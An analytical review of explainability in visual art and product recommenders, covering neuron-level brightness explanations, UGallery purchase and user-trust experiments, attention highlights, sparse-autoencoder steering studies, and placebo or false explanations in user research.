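To test the effect of brightness on rank, one could add a constant to every pixel, or subtract one, then compute the new embedding and rank the edited painting against the rest of the stock. A painting at the top of the list will probably fall after almost any edit, because it becomes less like the customer's purchases, so one would need to compare the result with those of equally large changes to hue or contrast. The evidence would be stronger if the painting rose when brightened and fell when darkened. To find neuron 598's part in the effect, one could darken the painting again while keeping the neuron at its original value, and see how much less the similarity falls.

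A picture's rank may depend on brightness even if neuron 598 plays no part, because other neurons can respond to brightness too. "Because it is bright" would then be a fair explanation. It is also possible that neuron 598 responds to brightness and supplies much of the score, but changing the brightness doesn't change the rank. For example, darkening a picture might lower the activation of neuron 598 and raise that of neuron 3916, and the two effects could cancel for a customer who has bought both bright and dark works.

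The customer needs to know whether brightness affected a picture's rank. The gallery can test this by editing the picture's brightness and ranking it again, without examining any neurons. Finding a brightness neuron would mainly make explanations easier to produce, since reading a value takes less work than editing and re-ranking each picture. But the gallery would first have to check, on many pictures, that the neuron's contribution to the score predicts the result of the edits.

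Dominguez and colleagues did not run such tests, and the field has no agreed way to do so. Liang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Explainability in Multimodal Recommendation*, review recommenders that combine images with text, sound or other data. They list the lack of a common standard for checking faithfulness as an unsolved problem, and warn that explanations produced after the recommendation may not match how the model reached it. One system they review is trained with a related check, a penalty based on what happens when the evidence behind an explanation is removed.

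### How much of a purchase brightness could account for

A faithful explanation of the recommender may still reveal little about why people buy paintings. Dominguez and colleagues tested how well different features predict purchases at UGallery, using data from the 365 customers who had bought more than one work. In each of 1,629 tests, they ranked the works in stock by similarity to the customer's earlier purchases and checked where the customer's next purchase ranked.

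Their main measure, nDCG@10, is higher when purchased works rank nearer the top. If the customer bought one work and it appears at position r in the top ten, the score is 1/log₂(r + 1), which is 1 for first place, 0.63 for second and 0.29 for tenth. A work outside the top ten scores zero. Recall@10 is the share of purchased works that appear in the top ten.

| Features | nDCG@10 | Recall@10 |
|---|---|---|
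| AlexNet embedding | 0.103 | 16.0% |
| All explicit features | 0.046 | 8.9% |
| All except local binary patterns | 0.045 | 8.3% |
| Local binary patterns | 0.039 | 7.2% |
| Naturalness | 0.011 | 2.5% |
| Contrast | 0.010 | 2.2% |
| Entropy | 0.010 | 1.4% |
| Sharpness | 0.009 | 1.8% |
| Saturation | 0.008 | 1.9% |
| Brightness | 0.008 | 1.9% |
| Colourfulness | 0.005 | 1.3% |

Ranking by brightness alone put fewer than 2% of purchases in the top ten. A random order would put 0.3% there if all 3,490 works were in stock, or 1% if only 1,000 were. The paper gives neither the size of the stock at each test nor a random baseline, so it is unclear how much better than chance brightness did.

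Recall as low as 1.9% is possible even if customers are very strict about brightness, so the result doesn't show that they hardly care about it. Suppose every customer bought only works within 10 luminance levels of an earlier purchase, and that brightness in the collection is normally distributed with a standard deviation of 50. For a customer whose earlier purchase had average brightness, about 16% of the collection, or 550 works, would fall within that range. Ten works chosen at random from this group would include the next purchase only 1.8% of the time.

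The low score shows that brightness alone cannot identify which work the customer bought. In this example, the explanation "because it is bright" would apply equally well to hundreds of works the customer did not buy.

The study's comparison of single attributes also has a problem, because the cosine similarity of two positive numbers is always 1. For brightness values of 100 and 200, for example, it is (100 × 200)/(100 × 200). The published scoring rule would therefore rank every work equally on brightness. The researchers may have used another measure for single attributes, but the paper does not mention one. This makes the last seven rows of the table less reliable than the first four.

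Combining the seven attributes gave an nDCG@10 about four times that of the best single attribute, and the embedding scored more than twice as high as the combination. The embedding probably contains information about subjects and styles that the formulas miss, although weighting the attributes differently might narrow the gap. An explanation that listed all seven attributes would still leave out much of what makes the embedding useful.

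Dominguez and colleagues cite a 2017 study of film recommendation by Yashar Deldjoo and others, which found explicit visual features more informative than those from a neural network. They suggest that this result might be the opposite of their own because films differ from paintings, or video from still images, and say that the question needs more research.

The choice of network also affects how well a recommender works. In *A Study on the Relative Importance of Convolutional Neural Networks*, Deldjoo, Di Noia and colleagues tested AlexNet, VGG19 and ResNet50 in four recommenders that use product images. One of these, VBPR, learns from past purchases how much each customer values different visual properties. Among 606 buyers of baby products, VBPR ranked the next purchase in its top 100 for 13.0% with AlexNet and 20.6% with ResNet50. But AlexNet did better than ResNet50 in a recommender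 that uses image regions.

The choice of network also changed the kinds of products recommended. Using AlexNet's features, VBPR recommended one customer only trekking shoes, much like the customer's earlier purchases, but using ResNet50's features, it also recommended boots and socks. An explanation that is accurate for one network may therefore be wrong for another, even if the shop, customer and recommendation method stay the same.

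### Training a network to output named attributes

One can also train a network to output attributes that already have names, rather than look for names for existing neurons. In *Visually-Aware Personalized Recommendation using Interpretable Image Representations*, Packer, McAuley and Ramisa (2018) took a network trained on ImageNet and trained it further on labelled fashion photographs to output probabilities for several hundred attributes, such as "leather", "flared" and "distressed". They then used these probabilities in VBPR in place of AlexNet's several thousand values.

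The visual part of VBPR's score is

Σₖ wₖ fₖ,

where fₖ is the item's value for attribute k and wₖ combines the attribute's general appeal with what the model has learned about this customer. Like the cosine similarity, this splits exactly into one term per value. The difference is that each value now has a name, and its weight can be negative, so an attribute can lower an item's score.

The model was almost as accurate with named attributes as with AlexNet's values. Packer and colleagues measured how often it ranked a purchased item above one the customer had not bought. On 1.4 million items of clothing and accessories, it did so 74.4% of the time with named attributes and 74.9% with AlexNet's values, compared with 64.6% for a similar model without images. For men's clothing, the model was slightly more accurate with named attributes, at 72.6% compared with 71.5%.

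Packer and colleagues also designed an interface in which a customer can boost a named attribute, such as a colour, and get new recommendations. They demonstrated the idea but did not measure how reliably a boost produced items with that attribute.

An output's name can still be misleading. If most of the leather items in the training photographs were black, the "leather" output might partly respond to black, and only controlled pictures would show this. Brightness avoids this problem because a formula can compute it directly. A recommender could use average luminance as an input, and its term in the score would need no interpretation. However, other inputs might also respond to brightness, so this term alone might not capture the full effect of brightness on the rank.

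### Highlighting parts of a picture

Another approach explains a recommendation by pointing the customer to parts of the product's picture. *Visually Explainable Recommendation* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2018) used VGG-19 to describe each of 196 regions in a picture of clothing with 512 values. The model gives each region an attention weight and describes the whole picture with the weighted sum of the regions' values. The regions with the largest weights, perhaps a collar or a pocket, serve as the explanation.

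To check these highlights, the researchers showed online workers a customer's earlier purchases and reviews, and the customer's review of a new purchase. Two workers judged each new item. Each chose five of the 25 squares in the item's picture that might explain why the customer bought it, and a square counted as correct only if both workers chose it. The model's top five regions scored 6.7% on F1, a measure that combines precision and recall. A version that also learned from reviews scored 8.4%, and random regions scored 3.2%.

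The highlights therefore agreed with people's guesses better than chance, but the test did not measure whether the highlighted regions affected the recommendation. A region's contribution to the score depends on both its attention weight and how well its values match the customer and the item. For example, a region with a weight of 0.5 and a match of 0.1 contributes 0.05, while one with a weight of 0.2 and a match of 1 contributes 0.2. Highlighting by weight alone would pick the first region, even though it contributes less.

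Chen and colleagues describe the highlights as personalised, but their formula allows little personalisation. It adds the same customer-specific amount to every region of a picture, then applies a ReLU and rescales the weights. The added amount can make the weights more or less even, but it cannot change their order, except for ties at zero. Two customers who see the same shirt should therefore get the same top regions.

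Even an accurate highlight does not show which attribute matters. If the collar matters, the reason could be its shape, colour or brightness. Liang and colleagues describe a film recommender, MUA-RS, whose highlights seem more closely related to brightness. It highlights dark, tense regions of posters for people who like horror films, and bright, vibrant ones for people who like Disney films. But horror posters tend to be dark, so these highlights do not show whether the model responds to darkness or to other signs of horror. Brightening a horror poster and recomputing its rank would help to separate the two.

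### Sparse autoencoders in recommenders

Researchers can use a sparse autoencoder to look for nameable features in an existing recommender. Most of this work so far has used records of what people watched, listened to or bought, without any images. It shows how well a feature's label predicts what happens when researchers change the feature, but not whether visual attributes have their own features.

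In *Sparse Autoencoders for Sequential Recommendation Models*, Klenitskiy, Vasilev and colleagues (2025) trained a recommender on the order in which people rated films, then trained an autoencoder on one of its layers. For each of 19 genres, they found the autoencoder feature and the original neuron that correlated most with it. The average correlation was 0.44 for features and 0.20 for neurons. Part of this difference may be because they searched 2,048 features but only 64 neurons.

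The researchers then set the science-fiction feature to a very high value for one user, and all the recommended films were science fiction. Across users, raising any of five genre features steadily increased the share of films from its genre. Changes of less than 2 units usually reduced the recommendations' accuracy by less than 10%, but changes of more than 5 could reduce it considerably.

Klenitskiy and colleagues also trained linear probes to predict each genre from the same layer. The probes matched the genres much better than the features did, with an average correlation of 0.7. Yet adding a probe's direction to the layer changed the recommendations about as much as adding a feature's direction. This is a reason to be careful about inferring a neuron's influence on the output from its correlation with brightness.

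Steering works better in some recommenders than in others. In *From Knots to Knobs*, Spišák, Peška and colleagues (2026) tested two models that represent each user by the items they have interacted with. They labelled features using tags people had given films, such as "James Bond" and "Quentin Tarantino". To steer towards a tag, they shifted part of the user's total feature strength to either the feature that best represented the tag or the one most specific to it.

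In ELSA, a linear model, a 10% shift moved the recommendations towards the tag with either the most representative feature or the most unique one, though the most representative worked better. In MultVAE, a deeper model, the most representative feature failed completely because many tags shared the same one. The most unique feature helped, but MultVAE still did worse than ELSA. Spišák and colleagues therefore caution against assuming that the method suits every recommender.

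A feature may also have a sensible label but almost no effect. In *Monosemanticity in Recommender Systems*, Alfasi, Rzezak and Schechter (2026) studied fashion purchases on Amazon using a recommender that took no pictures as input. A language model labelled each of 50 features from the product information of the items that most activated that feature. Six of the features seemed to represent women's clothing.

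The researchers halved these six features or multiplied them by 1.5, and looked at the top 50 recommendations for each of 50 customers. The share of women's items was 52% with the weaker features, 53% without any change and 54% with the stronger ones, so each step was about 25 of the 2,500 recommendations. Alfasi and colleagues treat the shift as evidence of a causal effect, but an explanation based on those six features, such as "recommended because it is women's clothing", would be a poor explanation of these lists. Changing six random features by the same amounts would show whether even this small shift is specific to the features with these labels.

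The most useful template for testing brightness is a study of popularity. In *Opening the Black Box*, Ahmadov and Mansoury (2025) made two artificial versions of each user's history, one with only popular items and one with only unpopular items, and looked for autoencoder features that responded very differently to the two. Switching off the features that responded more strongly to popular items spread the recommendations more evenly over the catalogue, while switching off those that responded more strongly to unpopular items made the spread less even. As a control, they added random noise to the features, which evened out the recommendations much less than targeted changes to all the features did.

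A gallery could apply the same design to brightness. It would make a brighter and a darker copy of every picture a customer had bought, find the neurons or features that differ most between the two sets, switch them off, and measure the average brightness of the new recommendations. This test might be cleaner than the one for popularity, because popular and unpopular films may also differ in genre or age, whereas the two sets of pictures would show the same subjects.

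Meehan and Pauwels (2026), in *Learning Sparse Representations of Multimodal Content for Enhanced Cold Item Recommendation*, did use images. They trained an autoencoder to produce sparse embeddings directly from product content and past purchases, rather than adding one to a finished recommender. Their aim was to recommend new items that nobody had bought yet. The content was text and pictures for electronics, and text, pictures and video for short videos.

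Each item's sparse embedding had 32 active values out of at least 1,024. If the gallery used such embeddings, the similarity between two paintings would split into at most 32 nonzero terms instead of thousands, so an explanation could cover the whole score. Sparse embeddings also gave better recommendations than ordinary embeddings of about the same storage size, with nDCG@20 17% to 76% higher across four datasets.

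However, Meehan and Pauwels tested what the values mean only for music, using sound and lyrics. When a value was active, a track was on average about 14 times as likely as usual to belong to the genre that best matched that value. They did not run a similar analysis on the image datasets or change any values to steer the recommendations. One could start by computing the average luminance of each electronics picture and checking whether any of the sparse values correlates with it.

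## What users make of visual explanations

Customers can find a false explanation convincing or a faithful one useless, so the gallery would also need to know how they respond to its explanations. Dominguez, Messina and colleagues (2018) tested two kinds of explanation on UGallery's works in *Towards Explanations for Visual Recommender Systems of Artistic Images*, but neither kind used individual neurons.

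### The 2018 experiment

The group recruited people on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website that pays people for short tasks. Of the 200 who finished, 121 passed two attention checks, such as whether an elephant is heavier than a mouse. Each participant selected at least ten works they liked, then rated ten recommendations from each of two recommenders, in random order. One recommender compared AlexNet embeddings, and the other compared the seven attributes computed by formula, which had predicted purchases less well. After each set, participants rated from 0 to 100 how much they agreed with statements such as "I trusted the recommendations made."

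Participants were randomly assigned to one of three interfaces. Group 1 (41 people) saw no explanations. Group 2 (41 people) saw, next to each recommendation, the three most similar works they had liked. For recommendations from the formulas, group 3 (39 people) saw a bar chart of brightness and the other attributes, plus the single most similar work. For recommendations from the embedding, group 3 saw similar pictures, as group 2 did. An asterisk marks a significant difference from group 1 with the same recommender.

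| Recommender | Group and explanation | Understood why | Matched my interests | Satisfied with interface | Trusted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Embedding | 1: none | 66.2 | 69.0 | 69.9 | 69.3 |
| Embedding | 2: similar pictures | 83.5* | 80.0 | 76.6 | 75.9 |
| Embedding | 3: similar pictures | 84.2* | 82.3* | 69.9 | 77.7 |
| Formulas | 1: none | 51.4 | 53.6 | 62.1 | 63.7 |
| Formulas | 2: similar pictures | 74.0* | 61.7 | 61.7 | 62.7 |
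| Formulas | 3: bar chart | 70.4* | 56.2 | 63.3 | 55.4 |

Both kinds of explanation made people feel that they understood the recommendations better, but nobody checked whether they did. Even in group 1, which had no information about either recommender, reported understanding was significantly higher for the embedding (66.2) than for the formulas (51.4). The only difference this group could see was in the recommended works, so people probably feel they understand a recommender partly because they like what it recommends.

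The evidence on trust is weaker. For the formulas, trust was lower with the bar chart than with no explanation (55.4 against 63.7). For the embedding, trust was higher with similar pictures than with no explanation (77.7 against 69.3). Neither difference is significant, but Dominguez and colleagues write in their abstract that trust improved for the embedding.

They also misprint the significance threshold as 0.0017. It should be 0.0167, which is the usual 0.05 divided by 3 for the three pairwise comparisons between groups. If they used the stricter value in their analysis, they may have missed some differences, but probably not the one in trust between the bar chart and no explanation. If trust ratings had a standard deviation of 25 points, a gap of 8.3 points between groups of this size would have a p-value of about 0.14, far above either threshold. Each group would have needed about 190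 people for an 80% chance of detecting such a gap at the correct threshold. The experiment was therefore too small to show whether the bar chart lowers trust.

### Explanation mixed with accuracy

Within group 3, people trusted the embedding's recommendations, explained with similar pictures, significantly more than the formulas' recommendations, explained with a bar chart (77.7 against 55.4). The embedding may simply be the better recommender, so this doesn't show that similar pictures are the better explanation. In a fairer comparison, with the formulas making both sets of recommendations, trust was 62.7 with similar pictures and 55.4 with the bar chart, a difference that the paper does not mark as significant.

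The two groups that saw similar pictures for the embedding give a rough idea of how much ratings vary by chance. Their satisfaction with the interface differed by 6.7 points, almost as much as the 7.3-point difference in trust between the two explanations for the formulas. Some of the 6.7 points may come from the bar chart, which half of group 3 had already seen.

The layout also differed, because Group 1 saw five works side by side while the other groups saw one work per row. Some of the apparent benefit of explanations could therefore come from looking at each picture separately.

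To separate the effects of explanation and accuracy, the group needed an attribute chart for the embedding's recommendations. They ruled one out because they saw nothing interpretable in the embedding, although Dominguez and colleagues had proposed in 2017 to explain recommendations through neurons that correlate with these attributes. A chart could have used neuron 598 for brightness and neuron 2370 for saturation. It would have been imprecise, but it would have tested the 2017 idea and filled the gap in the design.

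Even the chart for the formulas may not have been faithful. It showed attributes that the recommender used, but perhaps not how much each one mattered. If the group compared the attributes on their original scales, brightness could be as high as 255 and entropy no higher than 8. Entropy would then have hardly affected the cosine similarity, even though it had its own bar.

### The group's follow-ups

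In their 2019 paper, Dominguez and colleagues analysed the same 121 people again and added ratings of effort and stress. With the formulas, group 3 felt significantly more insecure, irritated or stressed than group 2 (16.4 against 6.6 out of 100). More than half of this difference may have little to do with the bar chart, because group 3 also gave a higher rating for the embedding (13.3 against 7.6), where both groups saw similar pictures.

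The paper also calls it "very notable" that trust in the two recommenders differed significantly only when people saw explanations. The figures it quotes for trust are actually answers about whether people would use the recommender again, though the pattern is the same for trust. However, finding a significant difference with explanations and a non-significant one without them does not show that explanations changed the difference. That requires testing for an interaction, meaning that the effect of explanations depends on the recommender. Dominguez and colleagues report in their 2020 journal article that they found no significant interactions.

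They also fitted a model in which explanations increase understanding, understanding increases trust, and trust affects satisfaction almost three times as strongly as understanding does. But participants rated all three in the same survey, so people who already trusted the recommender might have said they understood it. The model is also hard to reconcile with the bar chart, where understanding rose by 19 points but average trust fell.

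The article also reports a second experiment, with 177 people and a recommender that used ResNet50. For each recommendation, the explanation was the most similar work the participant had liked. It appeared either automatically or on request, on a phone or a computer. Making the explanation optional had no significant effect. Across the four groups, understanding was between 79 and 84 and trust between 77 and 80, but agreement with "I used the explanations to decide about the recommendations" was only between 47 and 55. Because all four groups had access to explanations, we can't tell from this experiment whether explanations raised trust.

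Those explanations were also only partly faithful, because they left out the first of two steps. A trained network first chose 100 works using an average over everything the participant had liked. The recommender then ranked those 100 by similarity to individual liked works, which was the step the explanations described.

### Studies of photographs, clothes and other art

Newer studies of visual recommendation have not tested explanations based on neurons either. In *MOSAIC*, Yilma and Leiva (2024) asked 100 online workers to judge recommendations of paintings from the National Gallery in London, but they compared recommenders, not explanations. *FashionM3* (2025) describes a fashion assistant that 12 people tried for an hour each. One participant said its explanations were helpful for people who know little about fashion, but participants rated the assistant as a whole, so the ratings do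 not isolate the effect of the explanations.

In *Towards Explainable Personalized Recommendations by Learning from Users' Photos*, Díez, Pérez-Núñez and colleagues (2020) propose explaining a restaurant recommendation with a photograph. Their model searches other customers' photographs of the restaurant for the one the user would be most likely to take. They tested it on TripAdvisor reviews from six cities. A separate recommender chooses the restaurant, so the photograph might persuade the user without showing why the restaurant was recommended. For example, a user who often photographs desserts might see the restaurant's cheesecake, though the restaurant may have been recommended for its location.

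In ordinary recommenders, too, the most persuasive explanations are not always the most useful. In *Fuzzy synthetic method for evaluating explanations in recommender systems* (2024), participants most liked and trusted explanations that compared a recommendation with items they had already consumed. They also thought these explanations helped them most to judge the items and to do so quickly, but other kinds of explanation did better on both objective measures. The similar pictures in the UGallery experiment are the same type of explanation, so their high ratings may also overstate how much they help.

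### Empty and false explanations

Eiband, Buschek and colleagues (2019), in *The Impact of Placebic Explanations on Trust in Intelligent Systems*, included empty explanations as a placebo, because comparing real explanations with none can't show whether their content matters. They asked 30 people to use an app to plan meals for a mother who dislikes salad. Ten saw no explanations, ten saw real ones, and ten saw empty ones, such as a statement that the app needed certain details because they were "necessary for the algorithm". Two of the people who saw no explanations agreed that they trusted the algorithm and its recommendations, compared with all ten who saw real explanations and nine who saw empty ones.

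The app recommended salad for lunch. Nobody in the group without explanations chose it, but four people in each of the other groups did. However, the placebo also promised that the recommended meal would give the best result. This may have persuaded the four who chose salad in that group, since they all said they wanted the best result for the mother. Shymanski, Brue and Sen (2025), in *Not All Explanations are Created Equal*, used a cleaner placebo in chess lessons. It said only that the move the computer had already recommended was the most advantageous, while the real explanation named the tactic. They argue that most explanations raise satisfaction regardless of quality, so comparing an explanation with none is too easy a test.

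Bad explanations do not always increase people's trust in an AI. Nourani, Kabir and colleagues (2019), in *The Effects of Meaningful and Meaningless Explanations on Trust*, found that people underestimated an image classifier's accuracy when its explanations made little sense to them. Spillner, Ringe and colleagues, in *My, my, how can I resist you?*, gave people an AI's predictions to help them judge whether songs had won or lost the Eurovision Song Contest. Fewer people followed the AI when it gave plausible but unfaithful explanations than when it gave none.

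The closest existing test of true against false explanations in a recommender is in *Faithful Path Language Modeling for Explainable Recommendation over Knowledge Graph* (Balloccu, Boratto and colleagues, 2023). The study showed 164 people explanations for film recommendations, such as that a film shares an actor with one they had enjoyed. Some explanations were accurate, and others contained errors made by a language model. On a scale from 1 to 3, people who were not warned about errors rated accurate explanations 2.08 for trust and false ones 1.51. A plain "because you watched" explanation scored 1.67.

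Participants trusted the false explanations less, but only a third of those who were not warned correctly identified the errors. Warning people made them more suspicious but no better at spotting errors. Among those warned, 13.3% found the real errors and 22.0% reported errors in accurate explanations. The researchers wrote the accurate explanations by hand, so some of the difference in trust may come from better wording.

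These errors were about the films, such as naming the wrong actor. An explanation can also be true of the film but false about the recommender, for example if it cites a shared actor who had no effect on the ranking. A user can't detect this kind of error by knowing more about films, and the experiment did not test it.

### The missing experiment

To test the 2017 idea, researchers would show everyone the same recommendations from the AlexNet embedding and vary only the explanations. They would first have to find neurons that meet the conditions for a faithful explanation. Suppose a painting is both bright and vividly coloured. Darkening it moves it from third place to sixtieth, and neuron 598 accounts for much of the change, while making its colours duller leaves it in third place. The painting could then have any of four explanations:

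| Explanation | True of the painting? | True of the ranking? |
|---|---|---|
| "Because it is bright", from the neuron | Yes | Yes |
| "Because its colours are vivid" | Yes | No |
| Another painting's explanation, such as "because it is dark" | Often not | Often not |
| "Because our system selected it" | Yes | Yes, but empty |

The third row is a shuffled explanation. Researchers would randomly reassign the true explanations for a participant's ten recommended paintings among those same paintings, so each phrase would appear equally often in both versions. If participants trusted the true explanations more than the shuffled ones, that would suggest the content matters. But participants can see for themselves whether a painting is bright or dark, so they might reject a shuffled explanation because it misdescribes the painting, without learning anything about the recommender.

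The second row deals with this problem. "Because its colours are vivid" and "because it is bright" describe the painting equally well, and only the attributes' effects on the ranking differ. People who see a single painting can't tell which explanation is faithful, so they would probably trust both equally. Over many recommendations, though, faithful explanations should better help them predict what the recommender will do.

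The experiment should therefore measure more than trust. Researchers could ask participants which of two new paintings the recommender would rank higher. However, Gajos and Glassman's group found that results from such artificial tasks did not predict results from evaluations on actual decisions. In a more realistic test, participants could ask for brighter or darker works, and researchers would count how many they view before finding one they would buy.

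Each participant could see faithful explanations for one set of recommendations and unfaithful ones for another, in random order. If ratings have a standard deviation of 25 points and each person's two ratings correlate at 0.5, a study with about 80 people would have an 80% chance of detecting an 8-point difference at the 5% significance level.
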